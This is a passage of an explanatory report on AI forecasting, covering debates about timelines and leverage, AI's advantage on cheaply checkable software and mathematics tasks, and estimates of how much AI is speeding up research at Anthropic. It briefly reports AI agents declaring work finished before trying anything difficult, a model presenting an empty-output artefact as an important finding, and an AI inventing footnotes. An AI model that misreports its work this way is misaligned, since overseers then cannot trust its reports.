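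The calculation uses only the fact that the milestone hasn't arrived, but forecasters also see how fast AI is improving. If progress in 2027 and 2028 were very fast but fell just short of the milestone, the median forecast date should still be soon after 2028.

### Planning for the whole range

Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must believe most of the others are badly mistaken. The experts' own distributions are also broad. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030 and the 90th percentile was after 2050. Ord thinks summarising this as "four years" would mislead almost everyone, since most people would hear "three to five years".

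Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. According to Wiblin, Ord still had that median in August but could not rule out arrival within nine months.

Ord wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. Uncertainty doesn't justify planning around whichever plausible date suits them, he argues, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan only for the 80%. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because that may not happen until the AI is nearly here.

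But Ord also suspects that people who already work on AI safety neglect the later dates. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may be in the lead, and China may make its own advanced chips. Plans that depend on today's companies and politicians could be useless by then. Slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students, could be very valuable. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

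The strongest reply is about leverage, or how much good a piece of work would do if AI arrived at a particular time. In the forum discussion, Greenblatt accepts that distributions should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the situation they have to plan for is closer to today's, and the danger is greater if AI comes soon. Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

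Preparing for early arrival can be the better choice even when late arrival is more likely. Suppose early arrival has a 25% chance, but work aimed at it would do four times as much good as work aimed at late arrival. The expected value is then 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the early case and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for the late one.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions whether leverage is higher for early dates. Later arrival gives people time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem better. The note also estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future will be 30-50% more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a sudden takeoff could leave a few people with extreme power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do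 as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Even so, Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover have the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years, and that people who can do such work immediately should focus on the early part of that range. This largely supports Greenblatt. Other efforts to improve the future have the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away, which supports Ord. Greenblatt finds this the most appealing counterargument, but doubts that so much work should go to those other goals.

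Ord's case for slow projects also depends on the forecast. If TED-AI is roughly the point at which a book comes too late, the AI Futures Project's November forecast is much less encouraging than Ord's. It gives a 35-65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, so a five-year project started now would keep less than 65% of its expected value if the chance is 35%, and less than 35% if the chance is 65%.

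## Why is AI further along on tasks that are cheap to check?

A single time horizon doesn't show how much AI's performance varies between kinds of task. In April 2026, Greenblatt reported in the Redwood Research post on massive software tasks that AI's 50% horizon was about 20 times as long on one kind of task as on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected it to be about 4 times as long, and thought the true figure could plausibly be well over 100 times.

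These are software projects that are cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. The estimate assumes that the AI can spend about as much on computing and experiments as it would cost to hire a person for the same work.

Greenblatt estimated that AI's horizon on a random selection of ordinary tasks inside AI companies is a half to a third of METR's figure. The horizon on cheap-to-check projects would then be 40 to 60 times the horizon on ordinary company tasks.

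### Greenblatt's trials

Some of the evidence came from Greenblatt's own trials. Greenblatt wrote a program that coordinates a group of AI agents and keeps them working, then gave it two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. The instructions took an hour or two to write and covered the goals, which measurements to use and how to set up the work.

The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On one project, their version matched or came close to a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. On the other, their work was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was poor in both cases. The agents also tended to say they were finished before trying anything difficult, so Greenblatt had to prompt them to continue and remind them which measurements mattered.

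The AI systems did much worse on an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised heavily. They made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. A computer could easily check this result too, so the need for ideas probably explains why they made about a week's progress here rather than months' worth.

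These are one person's estimates. Greenblatt chose the projects, guided the agents and judged the results, and no human team did the same work for comparison. Greenblatt also didn't name the software projects, so nobody else can repeat the trials. But several runs with different instructions gave similar results, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain them.

### Two ways a cheap check helps

Cheap checks help first during training. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a company can collect millions of scores if a computer does the marking. The company can use the same scores to compare training methods and keep the better one. Scoring attempts and comparing methods both become slow and expensive if an expert has to read every attempt.

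Easy checking also helps after training, when the model is in use. The AI can write tests, run its program against them, change the program in response to failures, and repeat. A bad decision seldom ruins the project, because the next round of tests exposes it. The tests may be wrong too, but several AIs can write them separately, or one can keep improving them as it works.

This works only if small changes lead to a good solution. For example, an online shop can grow one feature at a time. Greenblatt thinks it is much harder to build software that way if it runs on many machines at once or depends on clever algorithms.

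To compare the two effects, Greenblatt considered tasks that a company can grade during training but that the AI can't easily check for itself, such as answering an obscure factual question when the company has the answer and the AI can't look it up. Greenblatt's impression was that AI is only a little better at these tasks than at tasks nobody can check easily, but far better at tasks where it can check its own work. If that is right, most of the advantage comes from the AI checking its work as it goes, and companies can't extend it to other tasks just by collecting more answers to train on.

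Training must still account for some of AI's uneven progress, because models have different strengths even on tasks that are easy to check. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In software engineering, it scored 164, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A computer can mark most benchmark questions in both fields, so the difference probably reflects what each company trained its model to do.

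### Why fixing mistakes lengthens the horizon so much

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance each hour of making a mistake that will ruin the project unless the AI fixes it. The table shows how the AI's horizon depends on the share of these mistakes that it notices and fixes.

| Share of mistakes fixed | 50% horizon | 90% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 69 hours | 10 hours |
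| 95% | 277 hours | 42 hours |
| 99% | 1,386 hours | 211 hours |
| All | No limit | No limit |

An AI that fixes 95% of its mistakes has a horizon 20 times as long as one that makes mistakes equally often but fixes none. Going from 95% to 99% makes the horizon another five times as long. Each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller improvement than the last, which is why Greenblatt expects superexponential growth to begin sooner on tasks where mistakes are easy to spot.

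In this simple model, the 90% horizon is always between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, expected a far bigger difference at the end of 2026, with a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A 50% horizon of two working years, for example, would be 250 times as long as a 90% horizon of two working days.

Random mistakes can't produce a difference that large, but differences between tasks can. Suppose 15% of year-long projects include a part that the AI can't do however often it tries. Even if it does everything else perfectly, it will finish only 85% of the projects. Tests can detect its failures on the rest, but it lacks the skill to fix them. It can reach a 90% success rate only on tasks short enough that such parts are rare.

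### A compiler and some rebuilt programs

Greenblatt also drew on a February 2026 demonstration by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Each copy claimed a task by leaving a text file in a shared folder, finished it, merged its changes with the others' and took another task. After two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they had 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites.

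Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, which had to be nearly perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. When new features began to break old ones, he added stricter automatic checks.

The agents couldn't get their compiler to produce a small enough version of the old-format 16-bit code that Linux needs to start up on ordinary PC processors. That code must fit within 32 kilobytes, and theirs took up more than 60, so their compiler relies on GCC, an established compiler written by people, for that step. The code their compiler produces also runs slower than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are switched off.

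Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he concluded that AI is automating software implementation, which makes design and judgement more important.

METR and Epoch AI have since tested this kind of work more systematically. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced the first results in April, and the full benchmark followed in June. An AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and can run the original any number of times. It succeeds only if the new program gives exactly the same output as the original on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, so the AI can't pass by storing the expected answers.

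In the best-known result from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 7 to 57 times the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for Opus 4.6, a range that includes Greenblatt's 20-fold gap. This is weak support for that gap, though, because Opus 4.7 is a newer model and the toolkit was one of its successes. The best rebuilt versions also failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's strict rule.

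Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed the most complex programs. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

Memorisation may have inflated these scores, since the original programs are public and the models have probably seen their code. But Epoch AI found that AI rebuilt several programs it showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that it apparently had. A more serious limitation is that few jobs come with a working version of the answer to check against. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a critique of METR's measurements, someone replying from METR's side acknowledged that the rebuilding tasks were less representative than those in METR's main suite.

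### Easy to check, or easy to divide?

A reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, doubted that AI's horizon on these tasks is months or years long. The reader imagined giving a project to an unlimited supply of people, each of whom works on it for a few days and is then replaced. Many projects would fail this way because nobody would understand the whole. But someone rebuilding a program can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, fix that case and check that nothing else has broken. A series of newcomers could finish the job this way, so the task may effectively be only a few days long.

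The reader predicted that such a relay would write messy code and make many mistakes wherever the tests didn't cover the work, and thought AI was failing in much the same way.

One episode in Carlini's project supports this explanation. When the agents had hundreds of separate tests to pass, each could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single huge task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. The result was as easy to check as before, but the extra agents no longer helped. Carlini himself had to find a way to divide the work. He had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only a random few, so each agent could look for bugs in different files.

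Greenblatt broadly agreed that the horizon might be only a few days by the reader's measure, but replied that even such a short horizon could have large effects. An AI that could do anything people could do in one-week shifts, with each person taking over from the last, might speed up AI research a lot. AIs may also be better than people at working this way, because they can absorb a predecessor's notes very quickly.

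The two explanations lead to different expectations about other work. If ease of checking matters more, AI should improve rapidly at a new kind of task once researchers find a way to score it. If it matters more whether a task can be divided into parts, AI will stay weaker at jobs that require keeping the whole problem in mind, even when the result is easy to score. The reader still thought that, on a cautious extrapolation, AI would outperform people on all computer-based projects within about two to four years.

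### Mathematics and the need for new ideas

Greenblatt's finding was limited to tasks that need no new ideas, but that limit no longer seems to apply in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and guided the approach, but according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude was far ahead by the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

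*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, when the previous record for a whole year was four. In a wider set of 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's progress therefore does not seem to come mainly from refuting conjectures with counterexamples, which are often quick to check once found.

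Some of the autumn's other achievements are closer to rebuilding a program. In September, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its paper *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were mostly translating a known argument into Lean.

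A low success rate is also much less of a problem when answers are easy to check. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model, or about 9%. An employee whose reports were right 9% of the time would be useless, because somebody would have to read all of them to find the good ones. When a computer can do the checking, the failures waste only computing time. Fewer than half of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer could check, though, and OpenAI had to withdraw three papers over a sign error.

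Results in mathematics therefore show that AI can find new ideas when testing them takes little time or money. They are much weaker evidence about research in which testing an idea takes weeks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment closer to that kind of research. AI agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that they had never seen. The agents could measure whether a technique worked, but each measurement was expensive. They ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

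### How AI does on harder-to-check work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which people have to grade by hand. The first test, in February, covered three tasks, and AI failed them all (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the standards that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

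That doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that every one of these results would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. A failing program would have produced an error message, but nothing in this experiment showed the AI that its conclusion was silly.

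In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that no model met the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot on work that needs judgement. Part of the 17-point difference could be chance, because there were so few tasks.

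The Remote Labor Index shows much faster improvement. It measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

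Some of that rise may have come from fixing faults that are easy to detect. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article cites a breakdown of the 2025 failures. Of these, 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as files that wouldn't open properly, and 45.6% fell below professional standard. If every incomplete or malformed project had been acceptable, the score would have been about 37%, close to today's figure. Many of them would presumably have had other faults, so better judgement must explain part of the improvement. A similar breakdown of Fable 5.2's failures would show how large that part is.

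Research taste matters most for the forecasts and is the hardest of these abilities to measure. In spring, Greenblatt thought AI's taste was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks, and that it didn't transfer well between fields. P-Zero Research's early results, which influenced the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, point the other way. But its tests have checkable answers, so a high score could reflect either general research taste or only skill at the kind of research decision that can be checked.

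### Is the gap closing?

The scores aren't direct evidence on this question. The Remote Labor Index rose by 39 percentage points in about a year, more than the leading models gained on the program-rebuilding benchmark between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but the two gains aren't directly comparable because each percentage depends on how hard the designers made the tasks. Tests can also get harder as AI improves. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its staff test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

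Time horizons are easier to compare, though few exist for harder-to-check work. In February, Epoch AI noted that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures but growing at about the same rate. Ease of checking isn't the only thing that matters, however. When one of the February tasks was to copy an article from one website to another, the AI made up the footnotes, even though anyone can see whether they are in the right place.

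The gap between METR's time horizon and AI's horizon on easy-to-check software projects may have widened. METR's November horizon was about a working week. The low end of the forecast for the end of 2026 is two working years on the projects Greenblatt had in mind. If AI has already reached that, the gap is now about a hundredfold, up from twentyfold. No published measurement confirms this.

AI could still be improving at other work even if the gap widened. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, still finds areas where the newest Claude falls well behind people, but says that these weaknesses no longer involve simple errors and have become harder to describe.

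For a forecaster, how fast horizons grow on harder-to-check work matters more than how far they lag. A 20-fold gap is 4.3 doublings. If these horizons double every 3.6 months, they will reach today's level on easy-to-check tasks in about 16 months, and even a 100-fold gap would take 24 months. If they double every seven months, a 20-fold gap would take 30 months.

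## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Some parts of AI research, such as making training code run faster, are as easy to check as rebuilding a program. Internal tools, such as a page that displays experiment results, usually either work or visibly fail. Researchers can also test an idea by training a small model, which may give a score within hours.

Other parts of AI research take a long time or a lot of compute to check. A large training run can take months and use much of a company's compute, so researchers can't repeat it ten times to find the best settings. Small experiments help, but an idea that improves a small model may not improve a large one. Choosing experiments and interpreting their results require research taste, and this work is also hard to check.

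Nobody has measured how much of AI research is easy to check. In the July note for METR, Thomas Kwa assumed that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI, roughly the median answer when Kwa asked people. Coding isn't the same as easy-to-check work, though, because a subtle bug in a large training run may go unnoticed for weeks, and some work other than coding is easy to check.

If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and the researcher did the rest as before, the research would go at most twice as fast. But researchers can also change how they work. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who says that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. Someone who can easily test ten ideas has less need to know in advance which is best, so experiment compute replaces some research taste. Another researcher quoted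 there says they are now limited by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence about the overall effect is METR's November report on Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

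METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

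The estimated acceleration depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the trend in Anthropic's public models, but not the trend once its internal models are added. Including the internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9x.

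METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not contribute, but thought that factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

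METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" of this. In April, Anthropic had said that AI was mostly speeding up engineering and had less effect on research judgement.

The figures also mostly concern tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured. The AECI combines benchmark scores, and METR is unsure how closely those scores track wider ability. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result may not carry over to more complicated work. If AI is getting better at checkable work much faster than at everything else,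 the AECI would rise faster than AI's research ability.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra says the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing.

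Readers therefore have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that much of the missing evidence was open to interpretation. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

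The conclusion is easier to trust because it surprised the people who reached it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR also took a risk by criticising the redactions, since companies might be less willing to give it access in future.

On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a shorter review of Anthropic's report from August. METR agreed that the company's models in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause.

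In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

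### Why doubling progress takes so much labour

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much faster in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute, because faster researchers directly improve only the algorithms. If algorithms normally account for a share *s* of progress, and compute keeps growing at its usual pace, then:

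overall speed = *s* × speed of algorithmic progress + (1 − *s*)

For the overall speed to double, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast when *s* is two-thirds, and three times as fast when *s* is a half. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step allows for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on two inputs:

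speed of algorithmic progress = labourᵃ × experiment compute¹⁻ᵃ

Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling only one has a smaller effect. Cotra treats them as equally important, so *a* is a half. If experiment compute stays the same, output grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A year of doubled progress uses up about two years' worth of easy discoveries, while the human workforce has grown by only one year's hiring, so AI has to make up the difference. This raises Cotra's estimate of the uplift needed by now to perhaps 10x, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less. The figure assumes that experiment compute has grown no faster than usual, and it refers to uplift in the strongest sense, in which researchers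 do everything ten times as fast.

Greenblatt's model at Redwood Research has the same structure but leaves out the third step. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of progress to algorithms. The value of *a* matters a lot, and Greenblatt sets it at 0.55 but also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Value of *a* | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 5.3x |
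| 0.5 | 6.3x |
| 0.3 | 21x |

Estimates from other models vary nearly as much. Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's model to require an uplift of about 8x to double the pace of progress. Anthropic wrote in April that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Its staff had just reported 4x, so it seemed to mean about 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that figure. His formula implies that a 40x uplift would make progress more than five times as fast.

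### Eight times as much code

Kwa started instead with what Anthropic's researchers produce. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as before 2026. If coding was half of research and everything else continued at the old speed, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8x.

Cobb-Douglas rests on a particular assumption about how easily researchers can replace other work with coding. Kwa also tried a more general formula, like the one in the AI Futures Model that combines coding with experiment compute, and got almost the same answer.

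| How well coding can replace other research work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Well | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

When coding is a poor replacement for other work, researchers shift time to other work as coding gets faster. If the amount of code still rises eightfold, each hour of coding must have become far more productive. When coding is a good replacement, researchers do more of it, so a smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold increase, but wouldn't at most other values.

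The total also shows that coding doesn't depend completely on other work. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of thought, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled the amount of code, because researchers would have run out of time to think. This fits the researchers' remark about trying ten ideas instead of choosing one.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In one of METR's trials, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, near the middle of that range, the real increase is only about 4.4x. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, which lowers the estimated uplift to around 2x.

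AI also makes it easy to write code that hardly matters. Kwa has seen colleagues build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, or redo a whole statistical analysis for a single check, which nobody would have done by hand. If the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7x and the uplift to about 1.6x. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

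Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times over the next two quarters. The newer models didn't seem much wordier. Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5x from coding alone, not counting any help from AI with reading, planning or writing. Even a 1.3x speed-up in that other work would raise the Cobb-Douglas result from 2.8x to 3.2x.

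### What researchers report

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work, and by October the answer had reached 12x. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli thinks the format may encourage high answers, because people who would happily choose "12x" might hesitate to say that AI had made them 1,100% more productive.

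People may also base their estimates on unrepresentative tasks. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours, and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. That would be a fivefold speed-up, but only on one task that suited AI well.

METR had already criticised this kind of evidence in May. Reviewing Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey revealed little about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. METR was also wary because of its own trial in early 2025, in which it randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

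AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is no longer informative, but the gap between the developers' impressions and what happened still is. However, Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI than those developers did.

In February, METR (2026) reported that when it tried to repeat the trial with newer AI, more developers refused to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour and on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it probably underestimated how much AI speeds up developers.

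METR has also surveyed technical workers, and asked separately about speed and value (METR, May 2026). AI might write a tool in a tenth of the time, but the speedup adds little value if nobody needed the tool. According to Kwa, METR's participants reported an average uplift of around 2x.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade instead of how fast they felt. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the company's best AI instead of GPT-5.2, as Tadepalli reports. On the assumptions of Greenblatt's model, both answers imply a labour uplift of about 1.3x. The calculation for compute is:

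uplift = (1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 1.34

Asking people about a trade is better than an emoji poll because it makes them think about what they would lose. But the 1.3x figure is the uplift over an older AI rather than over working without AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 2x. The figure also describes OpenAI, and Anthropic's models or working habits may differ.

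The table puts the main estimates through Greenblatt's formula, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Source of the estimate | Labour uplift | Implied speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey, compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| Greenblatt's guess in spring | 1.55x | 1.2x |
| Kwa's estimate from code | 2.5x | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's staff survey in spring | 4x | 1.75x |
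| Anthropic's polls in October | 12x | 2.9x |

METR's estimates imply that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which would take an uplift of just under 4x on this formula, so the October polls look too high. Cotra's 10x is closer to the polls, mainly because Cotra is explaining a full doubling of the pace and includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If that difficulty is as large as Cotra thinks, staff could be right about a 12x uplift even though progress is only twice as fast. Kwa's estimate comes from the second quarter and may be out of date, since the models and the amount of code were both growing quickly.

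### Would Anthropic fire 98% of its researchers?

Tadepalli at first accepted an uplift of about 7x, enough to account for the part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. He changed his mind after working out what it would mean. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI. Tadepalli suspects that few of the company's researchers would agree.

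The compute figure follows from Greenblatt's formula. The 98% figure comes from assuming that a team's effective speed rises with the square root of its size, so that a team one forty-ninth as large is one-seventh as fast. Real companies wouldn't fit this rule exactly, because a few dozen remaining employees couldn't know everything that a few thousand people had known. Most people also find it hard to imagine working with either 2% of their colleagues or none of their tools.

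Even so, the comparison is useful because it is close to the definition of AI R&D parity, which compares firing all the researchers and engineers with going back to the AI of 2020. Anyone who believes in a 7x or 12x uplift at Anthropic should also believe that the company is close to parity. That is hard to accept given METR's finding that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. An uplift of 2x to 4x is much easier to reconcile with that finding.

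### Did experiment compute do part of the work?

A lower uplift could still produce the acceleration METR found if researchers also had more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli points out, not in experiment compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, twice the usual amount of experiment compute would speed up overall progress by 1.24x, even with no change in labour.

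Tadepalli thinks this almost certainly happened, because a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive should give them more compute. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as fast and the company also gives them 2.5 times the usual experiment compute, algorithmic progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. That is enough to double overall progress, which would require a 5.3x uplift under Greenblatt's formula if compute stayed on trend. The 2.5x figure also happens to match Kwa's central estimate.

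Tadepalli extended the argument in a post on 28 November. If a company increases labour and experiment compute in the same proportion, the formula attributes 55% of the resulting acceleration to labour and 45% to compute. METR had attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that 80% is divided in the same ratio, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and experiment compute for 36%, with the other 20% still unexplained.

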